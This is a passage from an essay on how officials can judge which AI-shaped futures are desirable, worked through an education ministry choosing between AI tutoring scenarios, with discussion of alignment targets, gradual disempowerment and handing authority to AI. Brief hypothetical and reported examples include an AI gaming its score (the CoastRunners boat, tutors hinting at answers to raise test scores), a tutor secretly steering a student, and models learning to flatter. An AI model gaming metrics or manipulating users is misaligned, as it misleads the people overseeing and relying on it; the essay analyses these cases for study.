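Mathers raised a more basic question: if people are so bad at describing utopia, why should they be any better at describing viatopia? Wiblin suggested to MacAskill that the idea might be slightly vacuous, since it amounts to reaching a good future by first reaching a position from which a good future is likely. MacAskill accepted that viatopia is a framework for organising thought and "not the most substantive thing", but maintained that it still leads to different recommendations, such as accepting slower medical progress to avoid a permanent mistake.

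A partial answer to Mathers's question is that people often know how to find out something they do not yet know. A doctor can order the right tests before making a diagnosis, and a country can write a constitution before its citizens agree on what laws they want. Wiblin suggested the constitution comparison, and MacAskill pointed to the US Constitutional Convention, where a few dozen men agreed on procedures that later generations could use and amend. But a doctor knows what health looks like and can eventually see whether the patient has recovered. Nobody has seen a near-best future, so there is little evidence about which societies lead to one.

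We therefore need at least a rough idea of which outcomes would be good before we can call a society on track. MacAskill relies on such an idea when he treats permanent dictatorship as a failure. The idea is much less detailed than a blueprint, and people can agree on it while disagreeing about much else, but it is a judgement about ends.

The steering conditions would give the ministry a reason to reject a school company that no parent could dismiss, and perhaps to avoid X while nobody knew how to rebuild a teaching profession. They would help less in choosing between AI assistants for marking and for exam drill, since either choice might leave a society's future equally open.

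## Whether technical alignment would make the judgement unnecessary

Many AI researchers work on technical alignment, which means making an AI system reliably follow its intended goals or values. If they succeed, officials might hope to stop arguing about which future would be best. Reliable AI might lead to a good future without anyone choosing one, or the education ministry could ask an aligned AI to rank X, Y and Z, then act on its ranking.

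### Aligned systems and good futures

Alignment is a property of a system relative to a target, such as its supplier's instructions or a set of moral principles. An AI tutor may do everything its supplier wants and little that parents want. Ethical desirability is a property of a whole future, which includes people who never use a tutor. A future can therefore be desirable or undesirable whether or not its AI systems are aligned.

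| | Good future | Bad future |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI | The ministry wants tutors that give teachers more time with struggling pupils. The tutors do this, and the pupils learn to read. | A company wants tutors that teach children never to question it. The tutors do this, and the company runs every school unchallenged. |
| Misaligned AI | An authoritarian ministry wants tutors to report pupils whose parents criticise it. The tutors send useless reports, and the parents keep their freedom. | The ministry wants tutors that improve reading. The tutors raise test scores by hinting at the answers, and the ministry closes its training colleges because the scores look so good. |

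The company's engineers have completely solved their technical problem, and the children are worse off because a less reliable tutor might have mentioned a rival school now and then. The parents who escape the authoritarian ministry do so only by luck, which nobody should count on.

Alignment still matters a great deal, because without it a ministry with excellent aims cannot count on achieving them. If MIRI is right that misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone, any good future may require alignment. But as AI becomes more reliable at doing what its owners want, their aims have more influence on the outcome.

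### Choosing what to align with

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind divides the alignment problem into two parts. The technical part is how to build values or principles into a system so that it reliably acts on them, and the normative part is which values to build in. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an AI agent trained to maximise its score circled endlessly and never finished the race. That was a technical failure, since nobody doubted that the boat should finish.

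People do disagree about what an AI tutor should do. Gabriel lists six possible targets, which would lead to different behaviour if, say, a boy of fourteen told his tutor to write his history essay:

- *Instructions*: the tutor writes the essay.
- *Expressed intentions*: it works out that he means an essay he could plausibly hand in, and writes that.
- *Revealed preferences*: it notices that he always abandons homework for games, and offers him a game.
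- *Informed preferences*: it does what he would want if he were rational and knew how his exam was going to go, and makes him plan the essay himself.
- *Interests*: it does what is objectively best for him, which might be to send him to bed.
- *Values*: it does what it morally ought to do, which includes being fair to classmates who wrote their own essays.

Gabriel thinks the first three targets are not enough. People sometimes want things that harm them or others, and those who have had few opportunities may have learned to want very little. The later targets avoid some of these problems, but they require somebody to judge what is good for the boy or fair to his class.

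Gabriel doubts that we can solve the technical part first and choose the values later, as some researchers hope. Reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI, rewards a system for maximising a number. This suits moral theories that maximise some good, such as utilitarianism, better than theories that give people rights no total can outweigh. If engineers build a tutor around average test scores, the ministry may find it hard to add a rule that the tutor must never humiliate one child to motivate the rest. Developers can now also train models on written principles, which makes such a rule easier to state, though not necessarily to guarantee. Even so, engineers may settle part of the normative question before any official has discussed it.

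An official would still have to judge which futures were good even after defining alignment so broadly that aligned AI would always produce a good future. Nobody could tell whether a system met that definition without first knowing which futures were good. Gabriel's "maximalist" conception, aligning AI with the best scheme of values for a whole society or the world, comes close to this definition.

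Gabriel looks for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, which he thinks they can do without agreeing on the true moral theory. He considers three ways to find them: starting from human rights, asking what people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or position in society, and voting after public discussion. Human rights have support in many traditions, but the most widely accepted ones mainly forbid things and give little help in choosing goals. Existing codes of AI ethics have a similar weakness. Gabriel cites a review of 84 codes, which found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but differed substantially on what those principles meant.

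*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a survey of the field, found that normative work on alignment was rarer than technical work and seldom set out a process that people could follow.

### A bad result from obedient systems

Giving each AI system a well-chosen target may still not produce a good society. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) points out that most technical discussion is about one person with one AI agent. Real societies have many people and many agents, and their goals conflict.

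Suppose two companies sell AI tutors, and each can choose whether to pay teachers to check the lessons. If both pay, each earns 3 million a year. If only one stops paying, it can undercut its rival and earns 4 million, while the rival earns 1 million. If both stop, each earns 2 million and the children get worse lessons. Whatever its rival does, a company earns 1 million more by stopping. Each company asks an AI adviser that is perfectly aligned with its owner's wish for profit, and each adviser correctly recommends stopping. Both companies then earn less than if they had kept paying, even though both advisers worked as intended.

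The companies might instead use advisers that cared about children. But an owner would probably soon replace an adviser that told it to accept 1 million for the children's sake. A law requiring checks would solve the problem if legislators thought better lessons were worth the higher price.

AI companies describe their own situation in similar terms. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives and researchers increasingly see a race they cannot safely slow on their own, and want governments and others to impose restraint. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had already signed a petition in July for international tools to slow development if AI began to advance beyond human control. Saying it cannot slow down gives a company an excuse not to, but employees who ask for ways to slow their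 own industry have less to gain from exaggerating.

Competition would be less of a problem if one company or government controlled all advanced AI, but everyone else would then depend on its goals. In 2023, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called control by a few companies the "number two problem" after the existential risks of AI, according to Fortune (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued in July 2026 that giving everyone access to a "personal superintelligence" would guard against such control. Wider access might do that, but it would also add competitors. Even if every AI system obeyed its owner, a society would still have to decide how much risk to accept from competition and how much from concentrated control.

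### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI rebelling. People currently influence economies, cultures and states deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also because these systems need them. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income and consumers account for about 70% of spending. A government that makes its people too miserable risks losing its taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

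If AI can do most work better and more cheaply than people, companies and states depend less on people. Companies that insist on close human supervision lose business to those that do not, and states face similar pressure from rival states. Workers lose wages and therefore influence as consumers. A state that taxes AI companies and uses AI for policing has less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to countries that rely on oil revenues, whose governments can be less responsive because they need less from their people.

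The education ministry has a particular reason to worry. States built public schools partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. If AI replaced both, a finance minister might ask why the state should still pay for schools. Public schooling could decline before AI was good enough to replace these workers and soldiers, because people stop learning skills they expect machines to take over. Young people would stop applying to teacher-training colleges, and the resulting shortage of teachers would increase the need for AI tutors.

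Remedies can move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy what they needed, but the state they relied on for that income would no longer depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

Their argument rests on incentives and historical comparisons, and they do not estimate how likely the outcome is. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The comparison with oil states is also imperfect, since Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy. But Norway had democratic institutions before it had oil, which suggests that countries should strengthen theirs before AI replaces most workers. Aligned AI might also help. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would represent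 people's interests and keep up with faster-moving systems, though these delegates would have little bargaining power if the people they represented had nothing that others needed.

In its extreme form, the process leaves people unable to afford land or energy, which almost everyone would call a disaster. In its mild form, people may be richer than they are today but have little say in where society goes. Kulveit and colleagues consider this an enormous loss. Someone who values comfort much more than influence might think it a fair exchange, even if they agreed with Kulveit and colleagues on every fact about how the AI behaves.

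### Asking AI what people would want

The best argument for delegating the judgement is that people's present wishes are often mistaken, and AI could instead work out what they would want if they had better information and thought for longer. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, called one version of this "coherent extrapolated volition". Gabriel describes it as what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people we wish we were, and had developed further together.

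A father might prefer X because he thinks his daughter will get better marks from an AI tutor and make friends at the neighbourhood club. The aligned AI would correct any factual mistakes, such as not knowing that the club is about to close. It would then correct his reasoning and work out what he would want if he were the less competitive parent he would like to be. After doing the same for everyone else, it would look for what everyone's improved wishes had in common.

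This proposal has advantages over a ministry's verdict. It would avoid Nordmann's objection that judging futures today ties future people to present values. It would also give little weight to the contentment of the pupils whose company hid every alternative from them, because it would go by what they would have wanted if they had known about other schools. And it might reveal moral mistakes that the ministry shares with everyone around it. Gabriel also thinks AI should not be tied too closely to present morality, since earlier generations accepted serious injustices.

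However, it assumes that better-informed wishes would settle on one answer. If the father first visits a lively classroom, he may come to prefer Y. If he first watches an AI tutor wait patiently for a child with a stammer, he may become more attached to X and interpret what he later learns in that light. The AI would then have to decide which order of learning was right.

Aligning AI with what people would want if they were better informed also assumes that better information improves people's goals. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that a person can be fully informed, reason perfectly about means, and still want to hurt others. If designers exclude cruel wishes, they apply a moral standard of their own. They must also decide whether to count animals and people not yet born.

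Combining the answers causes further trouble. Suppose that, after all the reflection anyone could ask for, parents fall into three equal groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | Y | Z |
| B | Y | Z | X |
| C | Z | X | Y |

Groups A and C prefer X to Y, so X beats Y by two to one. A and B prefer Y to Z, and B and C prefer Z to X, so Y beats Z and Z beats X by the same margin. Every option loses to another, so majority preference cannot identify a winner. The economist Kenneth Arrow later generalised the problem, showing that no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one can meet a few modest conditions in every case. Even if an AI had an accurate record of everybody's considered wishes, someone might still have to choose the rule for combining them. The difficulty would not arise if those wishes agreed closely enough, but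 nobody knows whether they would agree.

People would also struggle to check the answer. The ministry could test the AI on a smaller question by asking it to predict what two hundred parents would think after a month of visiting schools, and then arranging the visits. Accurate predictions would be good evidence that the AI can predict the results of a month's reflection, but much weaker evidence that it can predict what humanity would want after a thousand years.

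Even a correct answer might lack authority. Gabriel, following Rawls, expects reasonable people to go on disagreeing about morality whatever anyone discovers, and warns that imposing one doctrine through powerful technology could become a form of domination. The ministry could get valuable help by treating the AI's answer as advice, publishing its reasons and seeing whether parents found them convincing. To delegate fully, the ministry would have to decide in advance whose wishes count, how to improve them and how to combine them. Those are fewer decisions than a plan for society requires, but they are hardly less important.

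### Broader versions of alignment

Several recent proposals try to align AI more closely with what makes a future good. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, criticises the field for concentrating on preventing harm. It compares alignment researchers to twentieth-century psychologists, who learned a lot about mental illness before they studied what makes life go well. An AI tutor that refuses every dangerous request may still flatter its pupils and teach them little.

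*Positive Alignment* calls for AI that stays safe and also actively supports human and ecological flourishing. Because people disagree about flourishing, it proposes that users and communities choose the goals, with many separate bodies sharing oversight. A student who asks an AI tutor to stop her putting off work has consented to its guidance, whereas a tutor that secretly steers her towards greater ambition imposes an idea of a good life she did not choose. This distinction is attractive for an adult using a personal assistant, but less helpful for a school class whose parents disagree. If one family wants pupils ranked every week and another thinks ranking ruins childhood, letting each choose its own goals will not settle what the school does. The paper is largely a research programme, so it offers little evidence yet that developers can build such systems.

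In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) worry more about what people choose. Users say they want honest AI but tend to reward answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their approval learns to flatter. Kazeev and Phan would therefore train AI to be as competent as possible within the constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. An AI tutor could not tell a mediocre pupil that he was brilliant, even if the lie made him work harder, because a good result does not justify breaking a constraint.

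Kazeev and Phan leave other disagreements about values open, including one that exactly fits the ministry's case. People could judge an educational recommendation by its effect on earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion, and Kazeev and Phan treat disagreement over which goal to choose as a legitimate trade-off between values. Their constraints would rule out a tutor that lies but would not help to choose between X, Y and Z. Lawfulness also depends partly on legislators. Kazeev and Phan use the term mainly to mean that people should be able to rely on predictable rules that apply equally to everyone, and they accept that some existing laws are unjust.

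*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, also rejects the idea that alignment means satisfying preferences. According to Kazeev and Phan's summary, it proposes that everyone with a stake in an AI system should negotiate the standards it follows. This takes into account that an AI school tutor has obligations to more people than the pupil. Kazeev and Phan object that the parties might negotiate bad standards, for instance in a country where most people regard bribery as normal. The objection is fair, but somebody also has to choose the fixed constraints, and many people would want a say in that. A society could negotiate standards within fixed constraints, as legislatures do under a constitution, but it would still need a way to agree on the constraints.

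Kulveit and colleagues propose the broadest version, "ecosystem alignment", which would study how to preserve human values and influence in a whole society of people, institutions and AI systems. Researchers would measure, for example, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how complicated laws have become. This could reveal a loss of human influence that tests of individual models would miss. But if AI made 70% of those decisions, ministers would still have to judge whether that was too many and how much economic growth to give up to reduce the share.

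Even complete success at alignment might not be enough, because Kulveit and colleagues define alignment as satisfying what humans want and deliberately set aside whether the result is ethical or just. A society could suit its citizens perfectly while treating animals terribly. Kulveit and colleagues also say that we lack a compelling vision of how very capable AI could fit into society while people kept meaningful influence. Their research programme therefore needs some of the thinking about desirable futures that alignment was supposed to make unnecessary.

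### Prosperity and the handover of decisions

The journalist Kelsey Piper raised the same problem for a wider audience in a 2026 essay, *What happens if we build it and nobody dies?* She imagines that AI goes well and makes the world fantastically rich. According to Hanania, a commentator who was annoyed by the essay, Piper thinks the result might still be disappointing. He quotes a passage describing futurists' visions in which the economy grows a hundredfold or more, yet most people have little to look forward to.

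Many people with a hundred times as much money could find their own things to look forward to. But money cannot buy some of the things people value, such as being needed by others or having a say in what happens next, and Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to think that AI could reduce both. A society that avoided disaster and became rich would still have to decide what kind of life its new wealth should support.

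On 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Three days later, the news site Axios reported a common view inside Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios's sources said that some employees associated with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought humans would and should safely hand over authority to AI.

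Castro (2026), in Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In a post quoted at length in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he compared government by AI to autocracy. He doubts that autocrats make better decisions than democracies, but thinks that even if they did, people should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished government by AI from letting AI perform tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

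Critics could point to Amodei's earlier remarks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that in February he said "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases, and that in late 2024 he predicted AI systems would be leaders and give orders to humans. The first remark may fit his distinction, since a medical decision need not be political. The second was a prediction, which doesn't mean he wanted it to happen. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a reprint of Axios's follow-up, also mentions an old company slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box", though one slide is weak evidence of what the company believes now. Amodei in turn accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without building different products.

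Part of this quarrel is about safety and commercial advantage, but Amodei's comparison with autocracy would apply even to AI that was perfectly aligned and governed better than people do. The comparison depends on the judgement that a future in which people govern themselves, perhaps less competently, is better than one in which something else governs them well. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar judgement when he said that a cure for cancer in exchange for all human agency would be "a terrible sales pitch". Both views count against letting AI decide a society's goals, however accurately it could work out what people would want.

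The line between performing tasks and governing is hard to draw, however. An AI system that assigns children to schools is performing a task, but it is also deciding who will grow up with whom. If similar systems set the examinations, inspect the teachers and draft the education bill, the ministry may have handed over most of its power without deciding to. Amodei wants governments, companies, individuals and society at large to share decisions about AI autonomy, according to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*. A useful test would be whether parliament could take back the work of assigning school places the following year, which would require keeping some officials who knew how to do it.

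## Whether "desirable" is too vague to guide decisions

Even if people judge futures themselves rather than leave it to AI, "desirable" may be too vague to guide their decisions. Richard Owen, Phil Macnaghten and Jack Stilgoe, who support responsible innovation, admit in *Responsible research and innovation* that the idea may "intuitively feel right" but that its definition, its practice and the motives behind the policy are unclear. An interviewee in Elephant in the Lab's *Responsible innovation* says that policymakers cannot currently tell a good societal impact from an undesirable one. Robots, for example, look bad to someone who fears for jobs and good to someone who thinks society needs disruptive technologies. A term is unlikely to settle an argument if nobody can object to it, and Brigitte Nerlich, whose criticism Raman (2014) discusses, points out that responsible innovation appeals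 to aspirations that sound unobjectionable, such as "ethical" and "democratic".

These critics are not all making the same complaint. An official at the education ministry who calls "desirable" too vague might mean any of four things:

- *No sharp boundary*: nobody can say how good a school system must be before it counts as desirable.
- *Several meanings*: the finance official means good value for money, a mother means good for her son, and a philosopher means good all things considered.
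- *Thin scenarios*: "AI tutors have replaced most classroom teaching" leaves out too much for anyone to judge it.
- *No way to be wrong*: whatever the schools are like in 2036, the officials who called them desirable can say they were right.

A definition would help with the several meanings, but it would not add any detail to a thin scenario.

### Comparing without a threshold

Many useful words have no sharp boundary. People can see which of two sisters is taller without knowing the exact height at which a person becomes tall. Similarly, the ministry has to decide whether Y is better than X and Z, and it can do that without knowing where "desirable" begins.

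The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (2008) argues similarly in his lecture *The Idea of Justice* that political philosophers have put too much effort into describing a perfectly just society, which people do not need in order to compare two imperfect ones. Someone can prefer a Picasso to a Dali without knowing what the perfect picture would be, and knowing that Everest is the highest mountain does not help anyone compare Kilimanjaro with Mount McKinley. More than 40 million Americans had no medical insurance when Sen gave the lecture, and he thought that solving this problem alone would clearly make the United States more just, though still far from perfect.

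Sen adds that even a full description of the ideal would not be enough to rank societies that fall short of it. One society may restrict speech, and another may leave the poor without doctors. To say which is further from the ideal, we would need a way to weigh these failings against each other, which the description does not provide.

Other philosophers think Sen goes too far. Valentini, in *A Paradigm Shift in Theorizing about Justice?*, replies that a complete theory should also be able to say when a society is fully just, and that Sen misdescribes Rawls, his main target. Rawls's principles do not prescribe one perfect set of institutions, since they might require affirmative action in a society full of racial prejudice and forbid it in one without any. Ingrid Robeyns, in *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010), raises the case of a society that could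 become more just in the long run only by sacrificing one generation for later ones. She argues that decisions about how to improve justice depend on some account of the ideal.

Robeyns's case matters if the ministry is considering putting ten years of pupils through a chaotic reform, because it would then need some idea of where the reform was heading. But if the ministry is choosing between X, Y and Z as they stand, Sen's argument holds, and the ministry doesn't have to describe the perfect school first.

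### What vague weights can still settle

The school scenarios differ in many respects, unlike Sen's mountains, which differ in only one. Suppose the officials score each scenario from 0 to 10 on three criteria. The numbers are invented.

| Scenario | Learning | Fairness | Children's social life |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: AI tutors replace most classroom teaching | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Y: teachers work with AI assistants | 6 | 6 | 6 |
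| Z: schools ban AI and some families buy it privately | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Y scores higher than Z on all three criteria, so an official must prefer Y to Z however they weight the criteria, even if they care only about learning or only about fairness.

X and Y are harder to compare, because X scores 2 points higher on learning but 3 points lower on fairness and 2 points lower on social life. If learning, fairness and social life have weights L, F and S that add up to 1, X's advantage over Y is 2L − 3F − 2S. Replacing S with 1 − L − F gives 4L − F − 2, so X beats Y only if L is greater than 1/2 + F/4. For example, if fairness has a weight of 0.2, the weight of learning must be greater than 0.55.

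An official can use this result with only rough weights. She must prefer Y if she gives learning less than 50% of the total weight, and X if she gives it more than 60%. The balance between fairness and social life affects the choice only when learning gets between 50% and 60%. So even a vague judgment, such as that learning matters most but less than the other two together, is enough to choose Y.

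The result is a partial ranking. Y is above Z, and the position of X depends on how much learning matters. Sen defends partial rankings because people can act on the comparisons they agree about, even though information may be missing and some conflicts between values may never be resolved. The partial ranking also narrows the debate. The officials can ask whether learning deserves more than half the weight instead of debating what education is ultimately for. They can also ask whether X could be improved. If free equipment and supervised study rooms raised its fairness score from 3 to 6, X would beat Y whenever learning mattered more than social life.

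Adding up weighted scores is itself a choice, because it lets excellent learning make up for unfairness. With equal weights, X totals 15 and Z totals 14. If the officials instead multiply the scores, which penalizes a very low score more heavily, X gets 96 and Z gets 100. Y beats both, with a sum of 18 and a product of 216. Its lead over Z depends on the scores but not on the method. If Y deserved only 4 for learning, Z would be better on learning and the weights would matter again.

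### One word with several meanings

None of this helps if the officials are scoring different things. Von Schomberg ties societal desirability to the goals of an EU treaty. *Responsible, Inclusive Innovation and the Nano-Divide* uses the term more broadly for "doing good" and reserves ethical acceptability for "doing no harm". It also calls research more responsible if it could benefit more of humankind. Suppose developing AI tutors made one country's schools slightly worse for a few years but gave free lessons to millions of children abroad. The project could be desirable for the world but undesirable for that country.

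AI researchers have the same trouble with "alignment". According to *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), they often switch from one target to another, such as from human values to user preferences, without explaining why.

To make "desirable" clear enough to guide decisions, officials should say for whom a future is desirable, in what respect and compared with what. This resolves some disputes. If a finance official says that X is better than Y for the budget, and a teacher says that Y is better than X for shy children, each can accept the other's claim. They still have to choose between X and Y, but they now know that they are weighing the budget against the benefit to shy children.

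Shared vocabulary can also hide a real dispute. At a workshop described in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026), participants imagined the world they would like to live in ten years from now and worked backward to the kinds of openness and governance they would need. The groups raised the same themes: social and economic justice, community and human connection, democratic governance, agency, and environmental sustainability. This is useful for finding out what people care about, but supporters of X could endorse human connection because AI tutors would leave the afternoons free for clubs, while supporters of Y could endorse it because children would keep their teachers. Both would agree to the workshop's list and still disagree over how the ministry should spend its budget.

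### Agreement without a shared theory

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, focuses more on the opposite case, which he calls an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on what to do but not on the principle behind it. One person wants to protect endangered species out of duty to nature, another because the species keep ecosystems stable, and a third because an obscure plant might provide a medicine. All three can support the same law. They need to agree on the result and on a fairly modest reason for it. Sunstein (1995) writes in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that when people get stuck on an abstraction, they move to something more particular.

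His best example is the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed on the ranking. Others wanted punishments that would deter crime at a reasonable cost, but no evidence linked small differences in sentences to the amount of crime prevented. The commission gave up on a general theory and based its guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had given in the past.

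One education ministry official may want to keep the training colleges open because she thinks people teach better than machines. A colleague wants to protect jobs, and a third is unsure and wants to be able to change course. They can agree to fund the colleges for another five years on the modest ground that the country could not quickly replace them. According to Sunstein, this kind of agreement is easier on the losers, who "lose a decision, but not the world". An official who wanted to close the colleges does not have to hear that his whole idea of education is mistaken.

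People can agree on a decision that is wrong. Sunstein acknowledges that the commission may have built ignorance or prejudice into its guidelines by basing them on past sentences. He also developed the idea chiefly for judges, who must decide many cases quickly and were not elected to remake society. He does not object to grand theories in democratic politics, where they helped bring about the New Deal and the women's movement. The ministry also cannot copy the commission's method directly, because there are no past school systems of this kind to average. Officials will find it easier to agree in this way on particular decisions, such as the colleges or the length of a contract, than on X or Y as a whole.

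### Adding detail to thin scenarios

A future in which people monitor their health at home with a cheap test sounds like one that everyone would welcome. In *Scenarios as “Grounded Explorations”*, philosopher of technology Federica Lucivero presents a longer version of this scenario, written for discussion with the developers of a real technology. The test analyzes patterns in a person's immune system and may one day detect diseases before symptoms appear.

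In her fictional scenario, patients start sharing their results on a website. A group of smokers use theirs to encourage one another to quit. Then a nineteen-year-old in Ohio arrives at a hospital in a coma, severely malnourished after eating only fruit to see how her results would change. Some years later, California offers people on low incomes public health cover if they test themselves every week. One woman ignores a message telling her to go to a clinic, and a year later doctors find that she has cancer.

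Readers can judge the details of this version. They can approve of the smokers' group but object to making health cover depend on weekly tests. A similar account of X would describe one pupil's ordinary day, including who notices when she has been crying.

Detail also helps to separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. *Examining the ethical and social issues of health technology design* sets out a plan for public discussions of health technology using multimedia scenarios. It distinguishes what would make an innovation desirable from how likely its effects are. People easily confuse the two. The paper cites a study of pregnant women in the Netherlands who had been offered prenatal tests, which found that the women's values influenced both what they knew about the tests and what they decided. Two parents who disagree about X may similarly have different classrooms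 in mind.

However, each added detail makes a scenario less likely to come true as written, and a detail such as a girl in a coma may influence readers more than it should. Asking people about particular features is therefore safer than asking them to judge the whole story. If they object to weekly tests as a condition of health cover, that objection will apply to many futures besides Lucivero's.

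### Checking a promise claim by claim

Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink (2011), in *Assessing Expectations*, partly answer the worry that nothing could show a judgement of desirability to be wrong. They find three kinds of claim in the promises people make about new technologies: feasibility (the technology will work), usability (people will be able to use it as intended) and desirability (it will meet a need).

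One example is a chip for testing male fertility, which researchers at the University of Twente were developing. The chip counts sperm cells as they flow through a tiny channel under electrodes, because each cell briefly changes the electrical resistance. According to the publicity, men could test themselves at home, with less embarrassment and at lower cost to insurers, and would then hear the result from a gynaecologist.

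| Claim | How to check it | What the check brings up |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: the chip gives a reliable count | Ask who is making the claim, to whom and why, then visit the laboratory | The researchers themselves did not think it accurate enough to replace the decisive laboratory tests |
| Usability: men can test themselves at home | Describe every step, then discuss it with doctors, nurses and patients | A man may have to repeat the test many times, and somebody has to supply the chip and deal with the results |
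| Desirability: men gain privacy and everyone saves money | Ask what each group means by these benefits and look for conflicts | Some patients may want the freedom to avoid further tests at the clinic, while doctors may feel responsible for checking the quality of the result |

An AI company might promise the ministry that by 2036 every child will have the personal attention that only the rich can buy today. Officials can test whether the software works for a child who stammers. They can ask teachers which adult would sit with the seven-year-olds, and ask parents whether attention from a machine is what they understood by "personal attention". The promise could fail on any of these points, and the company would have to defend each separately.

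Lucivero and colleagues wrote partly in reply to Nordmann and Rip, who wanted ethicists to begin with a "reality check" on what the technology could do. They agree that claims about feasibility are often too futuristic, but argue that claims about desirability are too conservative. Promoters describe a transformed world and then praise it for familiar benefits such as health, safety and privacy, as if these would mean the same to the people living in it. Mobile phones, for example, changed what people expect of privacy and of one another's availability. A company that promises better essay marks in 2036 assumes that people will still care about essay marks when any pupil can have an AI write the essay.

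This is a good observation, but companies could abuse it. If parents object that children will miss their teachers, a company can reply that children in 2036 will not mind, which again puts its promise beyond criticism. Anyone who relies on a change in values should have to give a reason to expect it, as Hopster proposes, and explain why it would be an improvement.

Lucivero and colleagues also acknowledge a limit of the method. Nobody can yet know whether a claim about the future is true, so they examine whether it is plausible to a particular audience. They then widen the audience to include people with other kinds of expertise, and consider the history of earlier technologies. A claim that is still plausible after this deserves more confidence than an advertisement, though the whole audience may share the same mistake.

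Actual use is a harder test of whether a technology is desirable. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, argues that prediction cannot cope with the unknowns of technological change. He proposes treating the introduction of a technology as an experiment on society and holding it to the same standards as experiments on people: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and being just. Before trying out Y in a few districts, the ministry could write down that it will withdraw its support if, after three years, pupils spend no more time with their teachers than before. This would commit the ministry to a claim about Y that the trial could show to be wrong.

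A trial like this tests the expected effects, so it cannot refute someone who thinks time with teachers has no value. But others can still argue with him, for instance by asking whether he would accept the same arrangement for his own children, or whether he also thinks nurses should stop talking to patients.

### Tests of usable precision

A ministry that wanted to know whether its idea of desirability was precise enough could put it to three tests.

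To test whether "desirable" is too vague, two panels could separately score the same detailed scenarios against the same criteria. If one panel gives a scenario a 3 for fairness and the other gives it a 7, either the criterion or the scenario is too vague. If both give it a 3 but prefer different futures because they weight learning differently, the fairness criterion is clear enough and the panels disagree about values. They should score more than three scenarios, since two panels ranking three at random would produce the same order one time in six.

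People are unlikely to agree completely on which futures are more desirable. Stephen Breyer, who served on the Sentencing Commission, suggested ranking all crimes by how much punishment they deserve and comparing the list with those of friends. As for whether the lists match, he said, "I will tell you they don't." His remark was informal and concerned crimes, but it is a reason to ask panel members which pairs of scenarios they rank the same way rather than demand a full ranking.

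*Can the criteria reject a future that their sponsor favours?* A criterion such as "helps every child to fulfil their potential" rules out nothing, because supporters of X, Y and Z would all claim that their future meets it. "Every pupil has an adult at school who knows them well" would probably rule out X, even if the minister favoured it.

Detailed indicators do not always pass this test. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) grades policies on societal benefit by whether they identify beneficial uses of AI, offer incentives for them and measure the results. Two assessors could probably agree on the grades. But a government could score highly by encouraging many pointless applications, because the grades for identification and incentives depend on how thorough the policy is. *Responsibly shaping technology innovation for the energy transition* has stronger indicators.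 It builds on von Schomberg's criteria and divides ethical acceptability into six areas taken from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including dignity and equality. A solar panel made with forced labour would fail even if its sponsor liked it, though this is only a minimum standard.

Publishing a judgement helps its critics only if the reasons are specific enough to dispute. Critics can dispute "Y is better because pupils will see the same teacher every day, which we expect to make them less lonely", but they can do little with "Y reflects our values".

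These tests measure precision, but a precise judgement can still be bad. The ministry could define the most desirable future as the one with the highest test scores. Every panel would then choose X, because the definition leaves out fairness and social life.

### How the law manages with "reasonable"

Law depends on words no more exact than "desirable". According to Sunstein, American legislators could often create large regulatory agencies only by agreeing that regulation should be "feasible" or "reasonable", or should leave "a margin of safety". They left others to work out what those words required.

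Vague standards can cover cases that exact rules miss. A speed limit of 60 miles an hour is easy to apply, but it permits driving at 59 in thick fog. A duty to drive with reasonable care covers the fog, though it leads to some argument about what was reasonable. Courts reduce that argument over time by comparing each new case with earlier ones, so after enough cases about fog, drivers have a fair idea of what the law requires.

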